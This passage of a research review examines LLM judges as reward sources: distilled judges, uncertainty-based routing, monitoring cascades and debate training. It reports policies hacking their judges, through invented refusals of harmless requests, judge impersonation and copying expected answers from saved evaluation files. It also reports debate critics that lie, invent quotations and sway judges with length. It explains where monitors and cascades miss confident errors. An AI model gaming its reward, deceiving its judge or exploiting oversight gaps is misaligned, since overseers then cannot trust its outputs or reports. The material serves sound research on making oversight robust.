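| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
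| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by GPT-OSS-120B | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled (982 tokens on average) | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled from medium-effort reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Lower on average than with 982 tokens |
| 8B, distilled from low-effort reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with 200 tokens |
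| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | Hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Hacking |

Agreement on the fixed test did not predict the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement had rubrics but didn't reason, and policies still hacked it. The two 4B reasoning judges were within a point of each other in agreement, yet only the distilled one produced highly rated policies. The test responses came from a pool of other models, so they can't have included many of the outputs the policies later discovered.

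The researchers conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential, but the high ratings may show only that the trained judge and the gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, make the same mistakes. A judge that has copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning has probably copied its blind spots too, so a policy that learns to fool the copy also fools the original. A judge that learned only from scores has different blind spots, and GPT-OSS-120B gives low ratings to policies that exploit them. The Llama policy's outputs favor this explanation, at least for that policy.

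The creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues also fit this pattern, since neither their reference model nor the judges that did best by its measure reasoned before giving a verdict. In both studies, the most successful judges were those that worked most like the standard used to evaluate them.

The evidence that reasoning helps is better for tasks where researchers had an answer key. When Kenton and colleagues limited the judge's reasoning, the policy's accuracy began to fall sooner. Commit-first judging makes better use of the judge's reasoning, but it doesn't work for essays.

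Written reasoning can also mislead a weak judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges write a critique before their verdict, after it, or not at all. Writing the critique after the verdict produced the best policy in 12 of 16 combinations of policy, judge and test set. The researchers suggest that a small judge's mistaken critique may anchor the verdict that follows. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so any advantage over writing no critique must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

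### More accurate judges that taught less

Zhang and colleagues also found a case in which a less accurate judge was the better teacher. When GPT-OSS-20B rated responses from 0 to 10 instead of giving true-or-false verdicts, its accuracy fell in all four settings they tested, but the policies it trained improved in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings separated responses that would otherwise have tied, which gave GRPO more to learn from. (GPT-OSS-120B graded these policies, so the yardstick was again a close relative of the judge.)

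Lyu and colleagues compared a judge fine-tuned to check mathematical answers with the model it was made from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). But on hard prompts, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two kinds of empty answer on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Ordinary answers are hardly ever empty in these ways, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the flaw.

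Static tests work better when nobody is training against the judge. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which covers agents that operate phones, a judge's benchmark score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely its ranking of agents matched people's, across 30 versions of the judge. But training against a judge gives a model thousands of attempts to find the judge's weak spots, and ranking a set of agents doesn't.

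A more capable judge may also add little. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that, when the queries and rubrics were fixed in advance, a 32B judge trained policies about as well as a 235B judge or a proprietary frontier model. On trivia, Yue and Vance's far stronger judge led to about one more correct answer per hundred questions.

### When the yardstick is fooled

An 8B policy fooled a reference judge 15 times its size, even though that judge had never given it a reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of frontier models as their reference, and Raychev and colleagues used a 32B model, so a policy could in principle have misled either one too. A policy can't mislead the answer keys used by Wang and by Kenton and colleagues.

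A second model isn't necessarily an independent check. GPT-4.1 would have confirmed the Llama policy's high rating, perhaps partly because the same company made both it and GPT-OSS-120B. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge overrates confident answers by two points. The scores, and the disagreements between judges, are then exactly what they would be if confident answers really were two points better. A developer needs some outside measure of quality to tell these situations apart.

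That outside measure has errors too, and the calculation can't distinguish them from an error shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can solve this if their errors are independent, and they recommend measures that work differently, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge. Using two judges may not be enough. The scores of two held-out judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The two judges tended to disagree on the open-ended prompts, which have no answer key and are where a developer most needs an outside measure.

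Reading the outputs is a simple safeguard. Anyone who opened a few of the Llama policy's responses would have noticed the refusals. If a trick appears in 3% of outputs, there is a 95% chance that a sample of 100 contains it at least once. But the reader has to recognize it, which is unlikely if the trick is a subtle gap in a long proof.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a stronger judge

Strong judges can require a lot of compute. In the Meta and Yale experiment, hosting a reasoning judge took as many GPUs as training the policy. To get most of the benefit with less compute, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a fast reward model for comparisons where its uncertainty was low and sent the rest to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

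The reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, reads a prompt with two responses and predicts which response is better. Internally, it represents the pair as a list of numbers, φ. After training it, the researchers made one more pass through the training data to calculate a matrix Σ, which records how well the data covered each direction in which φ can vary. The uncertainty for a new pair is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

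where λ is a scaling constant. If a pair resembles the training data, u is close to 1, and it rises as the pair becomes less familiar. If u is above a chosen threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides.

The formula for u is meant to pick out the pairs that the reward model has too little information about. A simpler rule would escalate every pair with a predicted preference near 50–50, but that would include pairs whose responses are about equally good, where a stronger judge would not help.

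This example uses invented prices and accuracies to show what this could save. A batch of 1,000 prompts with four responses each makes 6,000 pairs. The reward model costs $0.0001 per pair and the strong judge costs $0.01. The reward model is right on 90% of the 4,800 pairs where its confidence is high and 60% of the other 1,200. The strong judge is right on 90% of the pairs in both groups.

| Strong judge sees | Cost | Accuracy |
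|---|---|---|
| No pairs | $0.60 | 84% |
| 1,200 random pairs | $12.60 | 85.2% |
| The 1,200 uncertain pairs | $12.60 | 90% |
| All pairs (no reward model) | $60.00 | 90% |

The gain in accuracy from escalation is the share of pairs escalated multiplied by how much more accurate the strong judge is than the weak one on those pairs. Escalating the uncertain pairs gains 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6), or 6 percentage points, while escalating random pairs gains 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.84), or 1.2 points.

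Xu and colleagues escalated the pairs a reward model was most uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1. On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right on 87.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 92.3%. Escalating the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs brought accuracy to 91.6%, compared with 89.1% when the same number were chosen at random. However, DeepSeek-R1 took longer over the uncertain pairs. When the evaluation took about 540 seconds either way, accuracy was 90.6% with uncertain pairs and 89.1% with random ones, which reduced the advantage from 2.5 points to 1.5. On RM-Bench, where the wrong response often has the more appealing style, escalating the most uncertain 44% of pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random pairs.

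It is unclear how much of this carried over to training a policy. On an earlier version of Arena-Hard, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons when trained with the reward model alone. It won 29.8% when 18.3% of pairs were escalated by uncertainty, and 28.5% when 17.5% were escalated at random. But escalating 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, worse than escalating none. Sending a few pairs to a better judge shouldn't do harm, so differences of one or two points may be noise. The two sources may also have combined poorly, since the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1's verdicts as near-certain while the reward model's preferences could be mild.

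Some developers can avoid the extra expense. Lee and colleagues spent only $1.60 to $2.20 on judge calls in each safety-training run that used Jev's probabilities as the reward, so routing would have saved them little. Ackermann and colleagues found that a policy trained with a 1.5B judge and a penalty on large gradient norms did as well as one trained with a 4B judge and no penalty. Training took 84 minutes with the smaller judge and 88 with the larger one.

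Other methods discard or shrink uncertain rewards instead of checking them. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, filtered out responses with highly uncertain rewards, using disagreement among three reward models as one measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes shrinking uncertain rewards. Neither method needs a stronger judge, but the policy learns less from unfamiliar outputs, which may be most of what it writes late in training.

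### Confident mistakes

Routing by uncertainty fails when the reward model is confident in its mistakes, and training tends to make such mistakes more common. Overrated outputs that look unfamiliar to the reward model go to the strong judge, which may reject them, but those that look familiar keep their reward, so the policy learns to produce more like them.

In the cost example, suppose the policy learns a trick that affects 1,200 of the 4,800 confident pairs, and the reward model now gets only 10% of those 1,200 right. Accuracy falls from 90% to 74%, but the strong judge still receives 1,200 pairs and the bill is still $12.60, so the developer would not notice the drop by tracking escalations.

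A random audit would detect when the policy has learned a trick that fools the weak judge. Sending the strong judge 240 randomly chosen pairs on which the weak judge is confident costs another $2.40. If the two judges make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 18% of these pairs before the policy learns the trick and 34% afterwards, a rise too large to be due to chance. The audit fails if the trick also fools the strong judge.

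Xu and colleagues didn't test routing under this kind of pressure. They showed that the reward model was less accurate on uncertain pairs, but those pairs came from fixed benchmarks. They trained their policies for one pass through about 20,000 prompts, with a KL penalty, so the policies may not have seriously exploited the reward model.

Before training, Wang rescaled each judge's score to match the chance that an answer was right. At step 57, the 7B judge gave a rescaled score of 0.82 to the solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A rule of getting help only when the score was below 0.7 would have missed this confident mistake.

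A well-calibrated judge can also become overconfident without changing. Suppose 100 answers score about 0.8 before training, and 80 of them are right. If training makes the wrong answers in that group four times as common, there are now 80 right and 80 wrong, and an answer that scores about 0.8 has only a 50% chance of being right. Recalibrating the judge requires gold labels for the current model's answers.

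Another common approach is to escalate when several judges disagree, but this misses errors that they share. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which choosing examples to label by disagreement among reward models did no better than choosing at random. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) trains a router to decide when a judge should reason, within a budget. To prepare the router for new conditions, the training gives more weight to the cases it handles worst. This may help when the outputs change gradually, but the training can't give extra weight to a trick that is missing from the router's labeled examples.

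### A judge that asks for guidance

The idea that an AI system should ask for help when unsure is older than AI judges for language models. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested that low confidence could trigger more human oversight. It also warned that well-calibrated confidence reports may be harder to get from a system that can plan how to deceive its assessors.

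Google DeepMind's safety plans include passing difficult cases to stronger oversight. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect judges to be cheaper and typically weaker than the policies they oversee, because the best available oversight is too expensive to use on every output. Such a judge doesn't have to settle every case, but it has to identify the ones it can't. Its confidence should therefore match how often the most reliable available oversight would agree with it. The cases it can't settle would go to a more expensive process in which people judge outputs with the help of AI systems.

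For monitoring models already in use, they suggest a cascade that starts with a filter that uses little compute. The filter should miss very few bad outputs, even if it flags many good ones, and each later stage should be more precise. Suppose 1,000 of a million outputs are bad, and the filter flags 99% of those and 5% of the good ones. The next stage then has about 51,000 outputs to examine, of which 990 are bad. The 10 bad outputs that the filter missed never reach the next stage, and neither does any bad output that the filter confidently judges to be good, so a cascade has the same weakness as uncertainty-based routing.

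Shah and colleagues acknowledge that language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty, and that a policy may behave differently because it detects that a judge is evaluating it. They list possible improvements, such as training a judge to state its confidence, checking whether its answers stay consistent when the input changes slightly, and reading its confidence from its internal activations. They also recommend testing judges on real outputs edited slightly to contain a failure. They propose a research agenda and don't measure how well such a judge would work as a source of reward.

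They also advise checking a policy with different techniques from those used to train it. The Meta and Yale experiment shows why the technique has to differ, not only the model. GPT-OSS-120B was separate from the training judges, but those judges had learned their reasoning from it.

### When there is no stronger model

A developer training its most capable model has no stronger model to consult. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, but they didn't test this. Experts could handle only a small share of the work. At ten minutes per pair, the 1,200 uncertain pairs from a single batch in the cost example would take 200 hours.

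Experts' existing work may be more useful than their ratings. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge learns to distinguish a set of reference answers from the policy's answers, and the policy's reward is the judge's estimate that its answer came from the set. Training on this reward alone worked as well as or better than training on explicit checks for arithmetic, code and chemistry tasks, but it required a sufficiently capable judge that kept training alongside the policy. In the same paper, a policy trained to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grants produced abstracts that passed as real more often than frontier models' did, with both AI judges and human experts, though this doesn't show that the proposed research was good. The method also doesn't reward the policy for writing anything better than the references.

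Tools can give a judge evidence that the policy's own account doesn't contain. For example, when an agent reports that it has saved a file, the judge can look for the file. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its visual interface, describes a system called ProRe that breaks an evaluation into small checks and carries them out in the live environment. According to the survey, this made rewards much more precise and agents more successful. Another system, SmartSnap, trains the agent to collect visual evidence as it works, so a lightweight judge can examine a few snapshots instead of a long record. This saves money, but the judge then relies on evidence the agent selected.

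For code, a developer can combine a judge with execution. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a model to write reasoning for programming problems, and the reward depends on both whether the resulting code runs successfully and how a reward model scores the reasoning. That reward model is trained to tell good reasoning from altered versions of it. According to the paper, a prompted judge is a weak substitute if its scores saturate, because the execution results alone then decide how the outputs in a group rank. Even then, training can still use the execution results, which persuasive writing can't change.

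Executable checks need protection as well. In early experiments in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents had access to a file system that contained saved results from previous evaluations. They found the expected answer to the current problem in those files and copied it word for word. The paper still argues for fixed, rule-based checks alongside AI judges, partly because its own judge proved hard to tune. After it was tuned on 15 directories of code, the judge matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

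## Using debate to help a weaker judge

A developer who has no stronger judge can use the policy itself to help the judge. In debate training, the policy writes solutions and also plays a critic, which is rewarded for persuading the judge that those solutions are wrong. A policy that learns to write solutions the judge can't assess should also get better at finding flaws in them, so the judge gets more help as the policy improves.

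*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training agents through debate. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that the agents reduce a question the judge can't answer to one the judge can. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example in which a model had to write a program that builds a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. The program refused only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. A weaker model, judging alone, tried the sample cases and accepted the program. A critic then pointed out that a tree with three nodes has a total of at least 5, so the program wrongly accepts a request for 3. The judge checked that case and rejected the program.

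If both sides argue perfectly, debate could let a judge limited to quick calculations settle any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that need only a modest amount of memory but may take an extremely long time to solve. But this shows only that a winning strategy exists, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, and training still has to find it.

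### The rules of the game

Kenton and colleagues trained their policy this way, using the same kind of mathematics problems and the same frozen judge as in their single-player runs. Each debate has three steps:

1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a visible solution.
2. The critic reads the question and the visible solution, reasons in private, then writes a critique. In most runs the limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, and longer critiques lost some reward.
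3. The judge reads everything visible and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct.

The solver's reward is r, the share of the judge's votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. In a longer version, the solver answers the critique before the judge votes, and its reward for this rebuttal is also r.

The same model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. In every debate, the training program picks one turn at random. It runs the debate once up to that turn, samples several versions of the turn, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. It updates the model only on the chosen turn. A critique is therefore compared with other critiques of the same solution, and is reinforced if it wins more votes than they do.

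When the model goes into use, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated attorney who argues one side regardless of the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, provided that the solver's first answers become more accurate. The reward does encourage lying. In one version of the experiment, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack.

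### A higher peak that lasts

The solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, between the single-player peak of 72.6% and the answer-key peak of 77.3%. Debate therefore closed

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

or about 45% of the distance between ordinary AI feedback and an answer key.

That percentage is uncertain because it is the ratio of two small differences, and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. If the true peak with an answer key were 75.9%, the lower bound that Kenton and colleagues give, debate would have closed 66% of the gap. They calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the single-player peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

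Under debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training instead of falling. This matters more than the peak itself to a developer who can't see when the peak occurs. The judge's MCC also held up for much longer. The solver no longer impersonated the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Some critiques worked as intended. In one problem, which asked for the smallest value of an expression, the solver's answer required a cubic equation to have three positive roots. The critic pointed out that the equation has only one real root, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

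Some of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A single-player policy trained this slowly would presumably also take longer to exploit the judge. The change in the solver's behavior suggests that the critic also contributed, but the main comparison doesn't separate the critic's effect from that of slower training.

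A steady reward is also hard to interpret in a debate, because both sides may be improving equally fast or neither may be improving. The researchers therefore matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Later critics beat the same solver more often until training was about 25% complete, and later solvers did better against the same critic until about 40%. After that, neither role made consistent progress. The solver's accuracy stopped rising at about the same time, still below the level reached with an answer key, and the researchers don't know why.

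Adding a rebuttal to the debate helped the weakened judge, which could hardly solve problems itself. Its MCC stayed highest when it saw a solution, critique and rebuttal, was lower without the rebuttal, and was lowest with the solution alone. Accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of the two-turn debate with the ordinary judge, which did not benefit from a rebuttal.

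### The critic fools the judge too

Those results depend on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The length evidently swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, whereas the solver has to prepare for any possible critique. Even with limits in place, the critic used bold type and capital letters and claimed to have found catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Against the weakened judge, it routinely invented quotations from the solution. In the three-turn version, the solver's rebuttals became just as theatrical, but accuracy still improved. Limits that keep a critic from overwhelming the judge can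 also keep it from explaining a subtle mistake.

Several other designs failed. Critics that did not train along with the solver produced results similar to or worse than having no critic, as did debates that allowed a draw. (The pairwise comparisons that made hacking faster involved two solutions and no critic, so they don't count against debate itself.)

The researchers also tested whether a critic can learn to tell the judge the truth. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, using reference answers. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved slowly. The policy can evidently learn to recognize wrong answers on these problems, so at least part of the difficulty is convincing the judge. The judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from,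 or it may change its verdict too rarely. This task is also harder than the critic's usual one, because the critic has to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious attacks, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers.

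Training depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, so a judge can give fewer correct verdicts and still be more useful for training. These invented figures show how this can happen when 80% of the solver's answers are right.

| | Right answers accepted (TPR) | Wrong answers accepted (FPR) | Discrimination | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 80% |
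| Harsh critic | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 43% |

The danger is that the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, which brings discrimination down to zero.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had nearly mastered the problems before training, both as solver and as critic. Kenton's team thinks this led Wells's team to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore have come from the model learning to work within that limit.

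The game's rules probably mattered too. Critics in that experiment could write several hundred words. In one version they also spoke last, and they learned to approve a solution first and then attack it when the solver could no longer reply. Since the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained also dominated the game until a word limit stopped them, the two experiments' findings conflict less than their main results suggest.

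### When a critic knows more than the judge

Without training, debate helps only some judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model solve programming and logic problems and critique the solutions, while a weaker model judged whether the solutions were right. They later added mathematics problems. They scored the judge out of 100 using macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The table shows the judge's score when it sees only the solution, when it also reads the solver's defense of it, and when it reads a full debate.

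| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solution only | With defense | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
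| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues compare debate with letting the judge see the solver's defense, and count five successes in eight pairings. But an ordinary AI judge sees only the solution. Compared with such a judge, debate gained 15 to 19 points in three pairings and 5 in a fourth, made almost no difference in three, and lost 5 points in the last. In mathematics, the solver's defense made every judge worse, so debate looks better when compared with the defense than with the solution alone.

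On the programming and logic problems, debate helped only when two conditions held: the critic classified solutions better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two programming pairings where debate failed, the critic had essentially no such advantage, even though it was better at checking answers than at producing them. GPT-OSS-20B, as the judge, did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it read only the solver's defense, but in 31% when it read a debate. In one case, the critic correctly noticed that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case for zero that the program didn't contain. The experiment had only five pairings, and the two conditions failed together, so it can't show which one matters more.

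Even successful judges may rely heavily on the critic. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference arises because the critic tends to be wrong on harder problems, but the researchers suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's claims without checking them.

Their critic could agree with the solver, and nobody was training it to win, so it had little reason to bluff. A commenter on the post objected that the setup was closer to a grader with assistance than to a debate. In the pairings where debate helped, rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdicts, which is consistent with the critic and solver having little conflict.

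The first condition may help explain why Kenton and colleagues saw the benefit of debate emerge during training. Their policy began slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems, so its critiques may not have helped much at first. As the policy overtook the judge, its critic could have gained the advantage that Elasky and colleagues found necessary. Kenton and colleagues didn't compare the two as classifiers during training, so this explanation is untested.

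### Is it necessary to train the critic?

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), researchers at Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many outputs and selecting those the judge favored. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. An open model then scored every exchange. This method costs about $500 per question, but it let the researchers separately vary how strongly each player was optimized.

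Best-of-n selection draws n outputs from the pool and keeps the one with the highest score. If the pool holds N outputs, the chance of ending up with the one ranked i, counting from the worst, is

(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ

With n = 10 and N = 50, the top output has an 18% chance of being selected, and the one ranked 25th has less than a 0.1% chance. The critic's selection instead favors critiques that lower the solver's score. Suppose the judge gives solution A 0.9 and solution B 0.7 when it reads them alone, and the strongest critiques lower these scores to 0.3 and 0.6. A solver selected without a critic gives solution A, but one selected against a strong critic gives solution B.

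On programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval raised their scores but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the decline. Selecting the most effective critiques made no further measurable difference, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough. Rebuttals helped on programming and visual logic puzzles but made results worse on formal proofs.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Kenton and colleagues that a critic has to train along with the solver, but both may be true. Selection works on one question at a time, so a frozen critic may cope with the best of ten samples and still fail against a policy that has learned a trick that works on nearly every question. Arcadia Alignment also acknowledges that its tests, on 28 questions, were too noisy to detect a small benefit from better critiques. Its researchers switched off the debaters' private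 reasoning to save money. Critics often listed several imaginary flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt them.

### What two copies of one model can add

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, proves that debate between models with identical knowledge has no advantage over ordinary AI feedback. The proof represents outputs as vectors and each model's knowledge as the set of directions available to it. Write K for the best score that the better model can reach alone, and η for the useful knowledge that only the other model has. Then

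advantage of debate = √(K² + η²) − K

If K is 0.8, the advantage is about 0.006 when η is 0.1 and 0.2 when η is 0.6. A small difference in knowledge therefore gives very little advantage, but the advantage rises steeply as the difference grows. For two copies of one model, η is zero, so the advantage is also zero.

Kenton and colleagues used two copies of one model and still gained two points. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the judge scores every output perfectly. A perfect judge has no errors to exploit and doesn't need a critic to point out mistakes. In the experiment, the critic could help by telling the judge what it had missed. The relevant difference in knowledge was between the critic and the judge, as in the first condition Elasky and colleagues identified. Young's formula doesn't measure this difference.

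The theorem suggests a limit on self-play. A second copy of the policy can catch an arithmetic slip, because it reads the solution afresh and might not repeat the mistake. But if the policy consistently treats a false theorem as true, its critic will too, and will have no good argument against it. A critic from a different model family might catch the error, although models from different families share many errors. It would also need its own training to keep up with the policy, whereas two roles that share parameters improve together.

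Competition can also waste knowledge that the debaters have. In one of Young's constructions, the best answer requires both models to contribute what they know, but each gets a bonus for arguing its own case instead. Suppose the answer is worth 1.0 if the models cooperate and 0.6 if both argue their own case. Once the bonus exceeds the difference of 0.4, both models argue their own case and never produce the better answer.

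Lechner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learning. In their model, the debaters must infer the judge's standard from its verdicts. They construct cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that a judge's errors can multiply the mistakes made in learning. In ordinary online learning, k false labels eventually lead to little more than k extra mistakes. In some debates, a problem that takes d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge takes a number proportional to d × k when k of the verdicts are wrong. These are worst cases, but they show that learning from a judge with a low error rate can still take many extra mistakes.

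### From mathematics to open-ended work

In one respect, debate might work better on open-ended tasks than on tasks where only the final answer counts, because a real flaw in the reasoning doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong. Elasky and colleagues found in pilot debates that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months. The judge then has to solve the problem itself, even after the critic has found a flaw. In a plan for an experiment, a hidden confound is a reason to lower the score, and a judge may be able to confirm it without designing a better experiment.

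But a critic can always find something to complain about in an essay or a research plan. When the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues found no mathematical error, it objected to the wording of the problem, for instance by asking whether the numbers had to be real. Such complaints won a few votes but rarely a majority, probably because the judge could still work out the answer. Without a definite answer, the judge would have to decide how much each complaint matters, and an exaggerated one might win a majority. A 150-word limit would also severely restrict a critique when the agent's work runs to millions of tokens.

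The nearest evidence from outside mathematics, code and logic concerns factual claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of little-known scientific and technological questions, such as how US policy treated supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. The debaters had not been trained to debate, and one of them always had to defend a false claim, whereas a solver free to choose its answer does not. The claims also had known answers, so the experiment didn't test matters of judgment.

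Rewarding critics for the quality of their criticism, as well as for winning, could discourage empty complaints. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model fine-tuned on experts' ratings of critiques in conceptual reasoning, where answers are hard to check. It agreed with the experts better than the original model did on critiques it hadn't seen, mostly because it was better at spotting poor ones, which other models had often written. The improvement persisted when the critiques were reworded, so it didn't come only from recognizing a style. But if this model supplied the reward, critics could learn to exploit it, as they could any fixed judge.

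Kenton and colleagues plan to try debate on tasks without checkable answers. They suggest training a smaller policy with a smaller judge and replacing the answer key with a more powerful judge held out of training. The policy in the Meta and Yale experiment fooled that kind of judge by inventing grounds for refusing harmless requests. A critic might have exposed the trick, but a high rating from the held-out judge wouldn't be enough to show that it had.
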